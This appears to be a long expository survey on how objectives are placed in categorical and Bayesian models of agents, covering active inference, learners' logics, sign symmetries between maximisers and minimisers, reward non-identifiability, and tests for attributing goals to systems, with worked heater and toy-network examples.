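In every model so far, someone has attached a function that scores outcomes or starts the feedback. The fitness function that selected rewards was also attached this way. Active inference, a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is an attempt to do without a separate score. An agent predicts what it will observe and then acts to make the prediction come true, so expecting to be warm takes the place of wanting to be warm. In other categorical work, a goal is a logical condition that a system's behaviour either meets or fails.

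### Predictions and their inverses

Smithe (2022), in *Compositional Active Inference I*, builds a categorical version of the theory, starting with inference and leaving action for later. Its basic part is the Bayesian lens:

- forward: takes a cause and returns a probability distribution over observations
- backward: takes a prior and an observation, and returns a distribution over causes

The prior gives the probability of each cause before the observation. If the backward part follows Bayes' rule, the lens is exact. Exact inverses often take too much computation, so the definition also allows approximate ones.

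For example, suppose a heater is equally likely to be on or off. The room is warm with probability 0.8 if the heater is on and 0.3 if it is off. A thermometer reads "high" with probability 0.9 in a warm room and 0.1 in a cold one. This gives two lenses in sequence, from heater to room and from room to reading. In the forward direction, the room is warm with probability 0.55 and the reading is high with probability 0.54.

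Now suppose the reading is high. The thermometer lens infers that the room is warm with probability 0.495/0.54, or 11/12. The room lens infers that the heater is on with probability 8/11 if the room is warm and 2/9 if it is cold. Together they give

(11/12)(8/11) + (1/12)(2/9) = 37/54 ≈ 0.685

Bayes' rule gives the same answer when applied directly from the reading to the heater, ignoring the room. Smithe proves that exact inverses always compose in this way, except at observations of probability zero. But the thermometer lens must use the right prior, 0.55, which comes from the forward part of the room lens.

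A statistical game is a Bayesian lens with a fitness function, which measures how well the lens performs in each context. A context consists of a prior and a continuation, which turns a predicted distribution into a distribution over actual observations. A thermometer reading doesn't depend on anyone's forecast, so the continuation gives the same distribution whatever the prediction. But a widely believed forecast of a bank run could help cause one, so in that case the continuation would depend on the prediction.

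The right-hand half of the context holds data here, rather than the payoffs it holds in an ordinary game. The objective is instead in the fitness function, which is part of the game itself but is still supplied by the modeller. Smithe remarks that the fitness function mostly determines what kind of game it is, and that the choice of lens is "somewhat incidental". The examples range from maximum likelihood to a family of methods in which the modeller may pick almost any loss.

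One standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a distribution q is from a distribution p:

D(q, p) = Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x))

The divergence is zero only when the two are equal. If an approximate lens puts the heater's probability of being on at 0.6 instead of 0.685, the divergence is about 0.016. But calculating this requires the exact inverse, which the approximation was meant to avoid. Variational free energy adds the surprise of the observation, minus the logarithm of its predicted probability, so that the terms involving the exact inverse cancel. For a high reading the surprise is −ln 0.54 ≈ 0.616, so the free energy is about 0.632. The free energy can fall because the approximate inverse improves or because the model predicts the reading better, and Smithe warns that it can fall even while the inverse gets worse.

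### Training the parts separately

In a 2024 post for the CyberCat Institute, Hedges explains how one could train the two inverses as separate problems, based on joint work with Smithe:

- The thermometer lens has the prior 0.55 for a warm room, and its continuation supplies the actual readings.
- The room lens has the original prior for the heater. Its continuation sends its forecast through the thermometer, obtains a reading, and uses the thermometer lens's current inverse to infer the state of the room.

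The room lens uses an inference about the room as if it were an observation. This is the same operation as pulling the comfort score back through the ventilator, but with distributions instead of scores.

The thermometer lens's problem doesn't involve the room lens's inverse, so one can finish training the thermometer lens first. Hedges says it is easy to prove that this order gives the correct overall inverse. He and Smithe conjecture that training both at once also works. That seems likely, because the thermometer lens should converge regardless of the room lens, and once it does, the room lens's problem stops changing.

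This argument fails once the lenses also learn their predictions. If the room lens changes its forecast of warmth from 0.55 to 0.9, the correct inference from a high reading changes from 11/12, or about 0.917, to about 0.988. The inference that the thermometer lens should learn therefore keeps changing while the room lens learns from the thermometer lens's inferences. Hedges and Smithe conjecture that such a system can fail to reach true beliefs even if its environment never changes. Hedges hopes that these interactions might also produce intelligence or creativity, but admits that nothing is known about how they behave. Nobody seems to have settled either conjecture.

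*AutoBayes* (Smithe and Perin, 2025) comes close to the problem. It begins by replacing the 2022 definition of a statistical game, which Smithe and Perin say did not compose well. In the heater example with exact inverses, the free energy of the whole system is the surprise of a high reading, 0.6162. The 2022 definition adds the losses of the parts, 0.6162 for the thermometer lens and 0.6146 for the room lens, and gives 1.2308. Smithe and Perin instead divide each loss into an energy and an entropy, which compose by different rules. The room lens, together with its prior, then contributes 0.6146 and the thermometer lens 0.0016, which add up to the correct total. They prove that this works in general.

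Even so, it isn't safe for each lens to minimise only its own share. The thermometer lens could reduce its share from 0.0016 to zero by inferring warmth with probability 0.9 instead of 11/12, but this ignores the prior, and the total would rise to 0.6179. Smithe and Perin acknowledge that the gradients of the separate losses generally don't combine into the gradient of the whole, because each part's parameters can affect the other part's loss. They expect that software can correct for this. Their result makes the conjectured failure more plausible but doesn't prove it, because Hedges and Smithe's local problems keep the prior in each loss, and a learner can reach the right answer without following the exact gradient.

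### A preference as an expected observation

These losses reward accurate beliefs, so an agent that minimised them would do as well in a cold room as in a warm one, provided it had predicted the cold. Active inference introduces preferences by treating some predictions as commands. In Hedges's example, connecting the prediction "my arm will rise" to the arm's muscles turns it into an instruction to lift the arm. When a prediction and an observation disagree, an agent can revise the prediction or change the world. If the prediction encodes a preference, the agent should change the world.

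Suppose the preferred probability of warmth is 0.9. The agent's model predicts warmth with probability 0.8 if the heater is on and 0.3 if it is off. The divergences of these predictions from the preference are

- on: 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.044
- off: 0.3 ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1) ≈ 1.033

The agent picks the smaller divergence and turns the heater on. The calculation uses no payoff function, but it depends on the 0.9 that someone chose. If they had chosen 0.2, the divergences would have been 0.832 with the heater on and 0.028 with it off, and the agent would have left it off.

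The divergence is only one term of expected free energy, the quantity that these agents minimise when they choose actions. A common version adds a second term, ambiguity, which is the uncertainty about the observation that would remain even if the agent knew every hidden state. If a hidden state, such as whether the boiler works, fully determines whether the room will be warm, the ambiguity is zero. If warmth doesn't depend on any hidden state, the ambiguity equals the entropy of the prediction. The next table adds a stronger heater, which always warms the room. Lower totals are better.

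| Option | Predicted warmth | Total if hidden states decide | Total if luck decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.3 | 1.033 | 1.643 |
| On | 0.8 | 0.044 | 0.545 |
| Stronger heater | 1 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

If the choice depends on hidden states, the agent prefers the weaker heater, because certain warmth is further from 0.9 than a probability of 0.8 is. No fixed payoffs for warmth and cold could lead to this choice, because expected payoff is linear in the probability of warmth and so can't be higher at 0.8 than at both 0.3 and 1. The usual explanation is curiosity, since turning on the weaker heater also reveals whether the boiler works.

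If chance decides the outcome, the agent has nothing to learn and behaves like an ordinary maximiser. Its total is then minus its expected payoff, where the payoff of each outcome is the logarithm of its preferred probability, about −0.105 for warmth and −2.303 for cold. That payoff function is a costate. So the payoff function is still there when the preference is written as a prediction, and the theory's real addition is the value it places on information.

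A preference also can't be an ordinary prediction, because an agent is supposed to correct its predictions when they are wrong. If the agent revised its 0.9 to match experience, then after a winter in which the room was warm 30% of the time, its preferred probability would be 0.3, and leaving the heater off would satisfy that preference perfectly. Someone must therefore decide which predictions the agent should not revise, much as someone decides whether an optimiser changes a network's weights or its input.

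In the doctoral thesis *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain*, Smithe (2023) proves results about perception and leaves action to future work. Smithe notes that active inference usually stores goals and plans in the agent's prior, often as a distribution over whole sequences of states. Smithe thinks it "unnecessarily crude" to hide so much in one distribution, because a plan may depend on goal states and on running totals of expected free energy. Smithe asks "what is the type of a plan?" but doesn't answer the question.

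### Goals as predicates

Smithe (2024), in *Structured Active Inference*, brings action into the definition of an agent by pairing a model of the agent's surroundings with a controller. Let S be the hidden states, O the observations and A the actions, and let a belief be a distribution over S. In the simplest case the parts are

- model: S → O, and S × A → distributions over S
- controller: beliefs × O → A, and beliefs × O → beliefs

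The model takes actions as input and outputs observations, while the controller does the reverse. Together they form a closed system that the agent can run ahead of time to see where its actions would lead. Smithe therefore calls the controller dual to the model. We can confirm this duality by matching the types, but we learn little about goals from it. In the surrounding text, the controller chooses actions that minimise expected free energy, but the formal definition requires only functions of the right types. A controller that turned the heater on whatever the thermometer showed would also make an agent. The closed system also contains only the agent's model of the room, and the real room may behave differently.

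Smithe proposes stating goals as predicates, which are conditions that are true or false of a system (or, in some logics, true to a degree). For example, a heater's goal could be that the room is at least 18 degrees whenever the heater has run for an hour. This might be true with the window shut and false with it open, so one has to judge it in an interaction context. Each system would have its own category of predicates, with rules for translating them when the system becomes part of a larger one. An agent that manages others could then give them their goals as formal specifications.

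This part of the paper is a sketch. Its only worked example of a predicate is a prior over states, which isn't a goal in any ordinary sense. Smithe expects, but doesn't prove, that we will be able to use a composite system's parts and their wiring to work out how far it meets a condition, as we already can for steady states. Smithe describes the paper as an announcement of work in progress.

Its treatment of plans is more concrete. Each state allows only certain actions, so a computer can check whether every action in a plan is possible when it occurs. Smithe regards this as a step towards formal verification. The check can rule out an impossible plan, but it doesn't show which of two possible plans is better.

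Later work has mostly addressed other questions. *Two takeaways from ACT2Infer* (Libkind, 2024) reports on a workshop that brought together category theorists and active-inference researchers, and describes active inference in terms of polynomial functors, which Smithe uses for an agent's boundary. Smithe and Perin's paper is about fitting models to data and does not cover goals or actions.

### A logic for learners

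The logic in *Learners' Languages* (Spivak, 2021) has more mathematics behind it. The paper starts from the learners of *Backprop as Functor* and proves that each one is equivalent to a machine whose states are the learner's parameters. In each state, the machine displays its current functions for predicting outputs and correcting inputs. When it receives a training pair, it moves to a new state. The toy network from earlier first displays the prediction function a ↦ a, then displays a ↦ 1.8a after receiving the pair (2, 6).

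The machines on any fixed boundary provably form a topos, a category rich enough to have its own logic. Spivak shows that this topos has a particularly simple form. It follows that a proposition about a machine amounts to a set of behaviours that also contains whatever remains of each behaviour after any input. The logic can therefore express "Every update follows gradient descent", which is Spivak's own example, but not "The weight is 1", because the next update changes the weight.

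A condition much closer to goal-directedness also passes. It requires that, after any history of training pairs, repeating the pair (2, 6) brings the prediction for 2 to 6. The toy learner meets this condition with a learning rate of −0.1 but not with −0.5, at which its weight never settles. So the condition distinguishes a learner that reaches the target from one that doesn't, which the label and loss alone could not do.

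A condition of this kind can't replace the loss, however, because the learner uses the loss to determine which way to move its weight. An observer can use the condition to check whether the learner's behaviour as a whole is acceptable. Somebody also has to choose the condition, including the 6, just as somebody chose the label. The theorems guarantee that the logic exists but don't determine which of its propositions describe a goal.

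That gap seems to have been hard to close. *Category Theory in Machine Learning*, the 2021 survey, credits Spivak with "opening up avenues" for specifying what a learner does. In a September 2021 talk with the same title as *Learners’ languages* (2021), Spivak said the machinery was ready but he now had to use it, and he titled the last part "Where I'm stuck". He wanted to know what makes things work, and what coordination and cooperation are. Spivak's 2026 paper on learning and mechanics uses the same kind of machine, but it is driven by a real-valued potential instead of a logical condition.

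## Can the objective be moved across the boundary without changing behaviour?

Modellers have put objectives in costates, optimisers, selection relations, rewards and priors. If two of these placements always lead to the same behaviour, we may learn something about the model from the choice between them, but nothing about the system.

### Sliding a minus sign

A learner that reduces its loss needs a minus sign somewhere. Cruttwell and colleagues put it in the costate, so their optimiser only adds. Capucci and colleagues use a costate of 1 and put the minus sign in the optimiser, which replaces a weight p with p − α∇p, where ∇p is the feedback. In the toy network, the second version sends back −8 and subtracts 0.1 times that, giving the same new weight of 1.8 as before.

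The sign can move because the reverse derivative is linear in the value it carries back, so multiplying the costate by c multiplies the feedback at every port by c. Let g be the feedback on the weight when the costate is 1. If the optimiser multiplies its feedback by s before adding it, the weight changes by s × c × g, which depends on s and c only through their product.

Not every part of an objective can be moved this easily. With the costate α(l) = −εl, the minus sign can move into the optimiser but the factor l can't, because the optimiser receives only the weight and its proposed change. Moving the minus sign also requires a linear backward function, and the heater's isn't linear because it subtracts a fuel charge. With a charge of five units per step, the best setting was 0. If the modeller negates only the comfort score and gives the dial to someone who wants the lowest number, the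 numbers for settings 0 to 3 become 8, −1, −10 and −11, so this person picks 3. To keep the room at 12 degrees, the modeller would have to negate the fuel charge as well.

### One signal for two networks

A generative adversarial network consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into artificial samples, such as pictures. The discriminator assigns each sample a cost, which should be low for samples from a real dataset and high for artificial ones. Capucci and colleagues train the generator by gradient descent, which lowers the cost of its samples, and the discriminator by gradient ascent, which raises that cost. They write that the networks “use the same training signal to enact a different update rule internally”.

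For example, let the generator have one weight p = 1 and produce the sample x = p. Let the discriminator have one weight q = 2 and assign the cost qx, which is 2. A costate of 1 sends 1 back to the discriminator's weight and 2 back to the generator's. With a step size of 0.1, the generator's weight falls to 0.8 and the discriminator's rises to 2.1.

Changing the shared costate to −1 would reverse both updates, so it can't make the two optimisers alike. An extra lens between the networks could make the optimisers alike by passing each sample forward unchanged and negating the feedback to the generator. Both optimisers could then ascend, and the opposition between the networks would come from that lens instead of from the outer boundary or the optimisers.

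The discriminator is also trained on real samples, so the diagram includes it twice with the same weights, and the backward pass adds the feedback from the two branches. If the real sample is 3, a costate of 1 on both branches gives the discriminator 1 + 3 = 4, and ascent raises both costs. To lower the real sample's cost relative to the artificial one's, the real branch needs a minus sign, which makes the total 1 − 3 = −2. No optimiser can supply that sign, because it receives only the total, so this part of the discriminator's objective has to enter before the sum.

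### Moving a player's goal

For games, Capucci and colleagues give a general rule for such moves. Take a lens from (X,S) to (Y,R) with forward function v and backward function u. Let ε be the selection relation of a player who chooses from X and receives rewards in S. Pushing ε forward along the lens gives a new relation, for a player who chooses from Y and receives rewards in R:

the new relation accepts y given k when y = v(x) for some x that ε accepts given x′ ↦ u(x′, k(v(x′)))

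The resulting function is k pulled back through the lens. Alternatively, we can leave the player unchanged and attach the lens to the arena's parameter port, which pulls the arena back.

Suppose the heater starts at 12 degrees with its original fuel charge, so that settings 0 to 3 give rewards of −8, −5, −2 and −7. Somebody replaces the dial with a remote control that has two buttons, Low for setting 1 and High for setting 3. The function v maps each button to its setting, and u passes the reward back unchanged.

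If we pull the arena back, the player chooses between −5 for Low and −7 for High. A maximiser presses Low, and the heater runs at setting 1. If we push argmax forward instead, the player has all four settings, but accepts a setting only if one of the buttons produces it and the other button does no better. This player also chooses 1, and rejects 2 even though 2 has a higher payoff. The player now refuses settings 0 and 2 because no button produces them, so the same rule can turn a limit on what players can do into a fact about what they want.

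The two descriptions have the same solutions once v translates buttons into settings. If two buttons had the same effect, though, the second description wouldn't record which one the player pressed. The single player who maximises the sum in the Prisoner's Dilemma also has two descriptions, which Capucci and colleagues call “equivalent but not the same”. They prove that pushing each player's relation forward and then taking the Nash product gives the same result as taking the product first and then pushing it forward. A modeller can therefore move the players' goals one at a time.

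In the simplest case, v leaves the choice unchanged and u sends r to −r. Pushing argmax forward along this lens gives argmin, the relation that accepts the choices with the lowest reward. A choice x maximises a reward function k if k(x) ≥ k(x′) for every alternative x′. This is equivalent to −k(x) ≤ −k(x′), the condition for x to minimise −k. A maximiser of k and a minimiser of −k therefore accept exactly the same choices, including ties.

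We can also move almost everything out of the player. Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2014), in *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games*, allow each player any selection function that always accepts at least one move. They then give each player a payoff of 1 when the selection function accepts the player's move, given what the others do, and 0 otherwise. Ordinary maximisers with these payoffs have the same equilibria as the original players.

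For example, suppose three judges vote for contestant A or B, and each wants to be in the minority. If all three vote for A, they all get 0, because each could have been in the minority by voting for B. If one votes for B, all three get 1, because neither of the others can get into the minority by switching. The judges' unusual goal is now part of the payoffs, and the judges only maximise their payoffs.

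### Splitting a person into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found the same freedom when trying to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which contains the person's rationality and biases and maps any reward function to a policy. The planner is much like a selection relation, except that it always returns a single policy.

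Even an observer who knows the policy perfectly can't recover the split. Every reward function fits, because there is a planner that ignores its input and always returns the observed policy. Every split also has a mirror image. For a planner p, define −p by

(−p)(R) = p(−R)

Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged. If p maximises, this is the same as the earlier proof about u and −u.

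Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a planner and reward. One of the simplest splits combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero. Another combines a planner that takes the best immediate reward with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person does. If someone sets the heater to 2 at 12 degrees and to 1 at 16 degrees, the first split treats this as a habit and the second as a liking for exactly those settings, but neither includes a wish for warmth. Simplicity also can't rule out the mirror image of a realistic split, because reversing the signs adds very little to the program's length.

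These results require a programming language in which operations like negation are short, which seems a mild condition. The paper also conjectures that a realistic account of a person is more complex than the trivial ones, and supports this by pointing to how much detail human biases involve. The mirror image doesn't depend on that conjecture, and it remains even if the person is observed in more environments. The paper concludes that an observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about rewards or rationality that observation alone can't supply.

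### What later identification results assume

Most later work assumes a planner and examines how much of the reward can then be inferred from behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) consider agents that choose each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its value, at a known rate β. Even unlimited observation of such an agent leaves the reward ambiguous in two ways. Rewards can shift between the possible results of an action if their average stays the same. They can also be changed by potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for going from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function on states that is zero where a run ends.

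Potential shaping moves part of an objective between the edge and the steps of a decision process. Suppose the value function at the right edge changes from V to V − Φ while the step's reward gains the shaping term. The Bellman update then gives

reward + γΦ(next) − Φ(x) + γ(V(next) − Φ(next)) = reward + γV(next) − Φ(x)

The last term is the same for every action in state x, so the best action doesn't change. For the two-state agent from earlier, with a discount factor of 0.9, let Φ be 0 in A and 10 in B.

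| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 1 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 9 |
| Remain in B | 2 | 1 |

The original reward favours being in B, while the shaped reward mostly favours moving there. With either reward, moving from A is worth 18 and staying for one more step is worth 17.2. But if the discount factor falls to 0.4 and the rewards in the table don't change, an agent with the original reward stays in A and one with the shaped reward moves.

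*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the same limit for rewards that depend only on the state and action: behaviour determines them only up to a potential. Skalse and colleagues note that data from several environments can narrow the range of possible rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that a reward learned from sufficiently varied environments can work in a new one, even when the exact reward remains unknown.

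None of this removes the mirror image, which the assumption that β is positive has already excluded. For one of the planners that Skalse and colleagues study, changing the signs of both β and the reward leaves every choice probability the same. In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) try to recover both payoffs and rationality from play in competitive games. They measure departures from rationality by a temperature, which is higher when play is more random. Only the ratio of payoffs to temperature affects play, so a payoff difference of 2 at temperature 1 and a difference of 20 at temperature 10 both lead a player to choose the better option about 88% of the time. Virk and colleagues distinguish such cases by assuming a fixed overall size for the payoffs. Reversing the signs of both payoffs and temperature would also leave play unchanged, and they exclude this by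 requiring a positive temperature.

An observer who makes weaker assumptions about the planner can infer less about the reward. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who compare pairs of options and may lean towards one of them by default. Suppose someone picks the first option 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of about 1. A reward that makes the first option worse by 2 fits this data if the default favours that option by 3, since −2 + 3 = 1. The paper proves that any reward can be made to fit in this way, so more comparisons of the same kind won't narrow down the reward.

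Making stronger assumptions risks getting them wrong. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) assumes that some players are approximately optimal, and looks only for a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses as the true one. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) expect every practical model of human planning to be wrong to some degree, and work out which modelling errors an inferred reward can tolerate.

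### A new payoff for the same chooser

So far, each change to the chooser has come with a matching change to the payoff. In the next table, only the payoff changes. Two people at the heater's dial start with opposite payoff functions. Both then receive the same new payoff function, obtained by raising the comfort target from 20 to 24 degrees.

| Chooser | First payoffs, settings 0 to 3 | Choice | New payoffs | Choice |
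|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | −8, −5, −2, −7 | 2 | −12, −9, −6, −3 | 3 |
| Minimiser | 8, 5, 2, 7 | 2 | −12, −9, −6, −3 | 0 |

The two learners also behave differently when the costate is −0.1. The optimiser that adds still moves the weight towards 3, but the one that subtracts a tenth of its feedback moves it from 1 to 0.92. A person who ignores rewards would leave the heater at setting 2. The placements are therefore different hypotheses about what would happen under other payoffs, even when they fit everything that has happened so far.

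*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to people with biased perceptions. A user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail. A static bias makes the user perceive success with probability u after a real success and v after a real failure. If an option really succeeds with probability μ, this user acts exactly like an unbiased user whose option succeeds with probability uμ + v(1 − μ). With u = 0.9, v = 0.2 and μ = 0.5, that probability is 0.55. Someone who sees only the choices can't tell whether the user's perception is biased or the options really succeed at these different rates.

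The observer can then intervene by making one option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, but a user with strong confirmation bias discounts failures of an option they already trust and keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that the next choice reliably separates these two users if the run of failures is long enough and the user trusted the option enough beforehand. The test doesn't work for a static bias with v = 0, because both users then see every failure as a failure.

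This observer knows which wire to change because they control the rewards before they reach the user. Without that knowledge, the mirror-image interpretation is possible again. When the comfort target rises, one theorist says that the person at the dial maximises and that setting 3 now has a higher payoff. Another says that the person minimises and that setting 3 now has a lower loss. They agree about every choice before and after the change, so no further choices can settle their disagreement over whether a maximiser and a minimiser have received "the same" payoff function. The test is meaningful only if something other than behaviour determines which wire carries the payoff and how to read the values on it.

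### What could identify the wire

Physical structure is one possibility. Suppose the comfort score reaches an automatic controller as a voltage. An engineer can disconnect the sensor, supply other voltages, and see whether the controller favours high or low ones. By this test, a voltage maximiser and a voltage minimiser are different devices, and swapping one for the other without rewiring would ruin the heating. With suitable wiring, however, both keep the room at 20 degrees. They differ in how the signal encodes comfort, and it would be odd to say that they have different goals.

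Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, look for the wire by experiment. In their example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right but slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, so choosing right succeeds with probability 0.7. If the experimenters change 0.9 to 0.1 and the mouse learns of it, the mouse goes left. Their algorithm uses such responses to work out which variables are decisions and which are the utilities they serve. The algorithm couldn't distinguish a mouse that maximises cheese from one that minimises missing cheese. The method also assumes that the experimenters already know how to measure and set each variable, which is part of the independent information the test needs.

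A designer's intent can settle the sign more directly. The discriminator's output is a cost because its designers meant low numbers to indicate realistic samples. Intent also matters for the thermostat, which wouldn't adapt if its heater began to cool the room. Kenton and colleagues argue that its designers would have built it differently had they known, so it counts as an agent only together with the process that created it. The CyberCat Institute's *Learning with Invariant Preferences* likewise allows preferences to come from a system's designer or user. But a system may not do what its designer intended. If an engineer types a plus for a minus, the toy network's prediction moves away from 6, even though the engineer still intends it to predict 6. The intent then describes the network's purpose but not its behaviour. And if an observer has to infer the intent from the designer's behaviour,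 Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies to the designer.

How people reuse parts may be better evidence. Hedges and colleagues point out that an analyst can change the rules of a game and keep a player's selection function, but must recalculate the payoffs of 0 and 1 for every new game. They add, in other work on voting games, that translating goals into payoffs can obscure the players' actual motivations. A part that stays the same while its surroundings change is a good candidate for the chooser. This counts against the trivial splits. If the planner ignores rewards, we would predict no response to a change in pay, and a reward for doing whatever a person does needs rewriting whenever the person does something new.

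Reuse is easiest to see in software, where the same optimiser may serve many losses. It is harder to use with people, because an experimenter can change someone's wages but can't give them a new attitude to money. Reuse doesn't remove the mirror image either. A library of maximisers and payoff functions can be mirrored by one of minimisers and cost functions, and every program built entirely from one library has an equivalent in the other. The sign matters once somebody combines parts from both. A minimiser attached to the heater's original payoffs would act like the earlier saboteur and leave the room cold.

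## Can a goal be read off a system instead of being supplied to it?

Capucci and colleagues say in their 2021 footnote that agency belongs to the model of a system and not to the system itself. If so, nobody can say where a system's goal is until someone has drawn the diagram. Other researchers start with an existing machine, animal or trained network and ask whether an observer may attribute a goal to it. Much of this research builds on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed that treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires is a stance that an observer adopts because it yields good predictions.

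If such a test returned one goal for each system, a modeller could measure the costate instead of choosing it.

### Beliefs first

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, began by attributing only beliefs to a system. They consider a machine with internal states, inputs, and a possibly random rule for the next state. An observer proposes a model of a hidden world that produces the inputs, and an interpretation map that assigns each internal state a probability distribution over hidden states. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the new state's distribution is the one that Bayes' rule gives from the old distribution and the input.

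One of their examples stores a whole number k, which goes up by 1 on the input +1 and down by 1 on the input −1. An observer can interpret this machine as working out which of two coins produces its inputs, one that gives +1 75% of the time and one that gives it 25% of the time. The probability of the first coin is then

3ᵏ / (3ᵏ + 1)

which is 1/2 at k = 0, 3/4 at k = 1 and 9/10 at k = 2. Bayes' rule agrees: starting from 3/4, another +1 gives 0.5625/(0.5625 + 0.0625), or 9/10. (The formula in the paper's appendix gives probabilities that add up to one half, which looks like a slip.)

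The same counter also passes the test with other coins. If the biases are 90% and 10%, the formula has 9 in place of 3, and the belief attributed to the machine at k = 1 is 90% instead of 75%. Nothing inside the counter supports one reading over the other. The inputs needn't even come from a coin, since the test checks whether beliefs are consistent, not whether they are true.

However, Virgo and colleagues show that some machines fail this test. If every internal state can follow every other with positive probability on every input, then, at least for discrete machines, every consistent interpretation assigns the same beliefs to all the states. A counter with a one-in-a-billion chance of jumping to any other number could therefore not be interpreted as having different beliefs in different states, although nobody watching it would notice the jumps. The exact test is therefore poorly suited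 to real hardware or animals. The paper leaves approximate versions to future work.

### Adding a goal

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) adds outputs to the machine and a goal to the interpretation. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision process whose states the agent knows only through signals. The machine counts as solving the POMDP if the beliefs attributed to it update correctly and if, in every internal state, it outputs the action with the highest expected discounted reward given those beliefs. Biehl and Virgo then call the machine and the decision problem together an agent. The reward is part of the interpretation, and the machine never observes it.

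Their worked example comes from a problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The machine stores a number m between 0 and 1, which the interpretation reads as the probability that the hidden state is 1. It takes action 1 if m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. These are the rewards in the interpretation:

| Hidden state | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | −4 | −3 |

The printed rewards don't fit the machine's actions. m = 1 represents certainty that the hidden state is 1, so action 1 would bring a reward of 4, but the machine takes action 2 and gets 0. Later gains are too small to make up for this. The numbers make sense as costs, and the title of Sondik's paper mentions discounted costs. With the table as printed, the machine is very good at minimising its own reward. Reversing every sign in the table repairs the example without changing the machine, so this published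 interpretation is an accidental case of the mirror image from the previous section.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) asked how many systems pass a test like this when the observer can freely choose the goal and the imagined world. They start with a policy, which specifies what the system would do in response to any sequence of inputs. The observer pairs it with a "teleo-environment", an imagined world that sends the system sensor readings and emits a success signal that the system can't see. The policy passes if it maximises the probability that success occurs at least once.

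*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) proves that every system is optimal for some teleo-environment, and that each deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some teleo-environment. For the second result, the observer imagines a world in which any departure from what the system does makes success impossible. McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", because it means that optimality for some goal can't distinguish agents from other systems by their behaviour. The construction resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's reward for doing whatever a person does, but here the observer invents the world as well as the goal.

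The observer also can't work out the system's beliefs first and add a goal afterwards. Suppose that after one step the system is either in world X, having already succeeded, with probability 0.9, or in world Y, having not yet succeeded, with probability 0.1, and it can't tell which. Action A would bring success in X and action B in Y. A second success is worth nothing, so A leaves the overall probability of success at 0.9, while B raises it to 1. The best system therefore acts as though it were certain of being in Y, even though Bayes' rule gives X a probability of 0.9. An observer who updates the attributed beliefs step by step has to condition on the system not having succeeded so far, even though the system has no information about whether it has. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering.

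### The good regulator

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that they said showed nothing can regulate a system well without being a model of it. Critics have pointed out that the theorem proves less. Virgo, Biehl, Capucci and colleagues (2025) prove a different version in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*. They start with a deterministic agent, a deterministic environment and a good set, which contains the combined states of agent and environment that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if a regulating set exists. A regulating set is a non-empty collection of good states that the system never leaves once it is inside.

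For example, suppose a room warms by one degree per step when its heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. A thermostat switches the heater on after any reading below 20 and off after any other reading. The good set is every state with the room between 19 and 25 degrees. If the heater is on at 19, the room warms to 20 and the heater switches off. The room then cools to 19 and the heater switches on again. These two states, on at 19 and off at 20, form a regulating set.

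The observer interprets each state of the thermostat as a belief that the room is at one of the temperatures paired with that state in the regulating set, so the observer takes a thermostat in the "on" state to believe that the room is at exactly 19. In either state, its norm is that the room be between 19 and 25. By the theorem, an agent is a good regulator exactly when such beliefs update consistently, always imply that the norm is met, and are free of contradiction in at least one state.

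A larger regulating set also works here. It pairs "on" with 19 to 24 degrees and "off" with 20 to 25, so the same thermostat's "on" state now represents only the belief that the room is between 19 and 24 degrees. The observer may use either set.

The norm is even less constrained. This thermostat, started at 19 with the heater on, is also a good regulator if the good set is 19 to 20 degrees, anything below 30, or all temperatures. For Virgo and colleagues, the good set specifies what should happen, and they don't expect to find it among the physical properties of the system. So the theorem derives beliefs from a goal that the observer has supplied.

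### Agents against devices

An observer could instead ask which description better predicts a system's behaviour. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg compare two families of explanation for observed behaviour: devices, which simply map inputs to outputs, and agents, which pursue an objective. The comparison gives a probability that the system is an agent.

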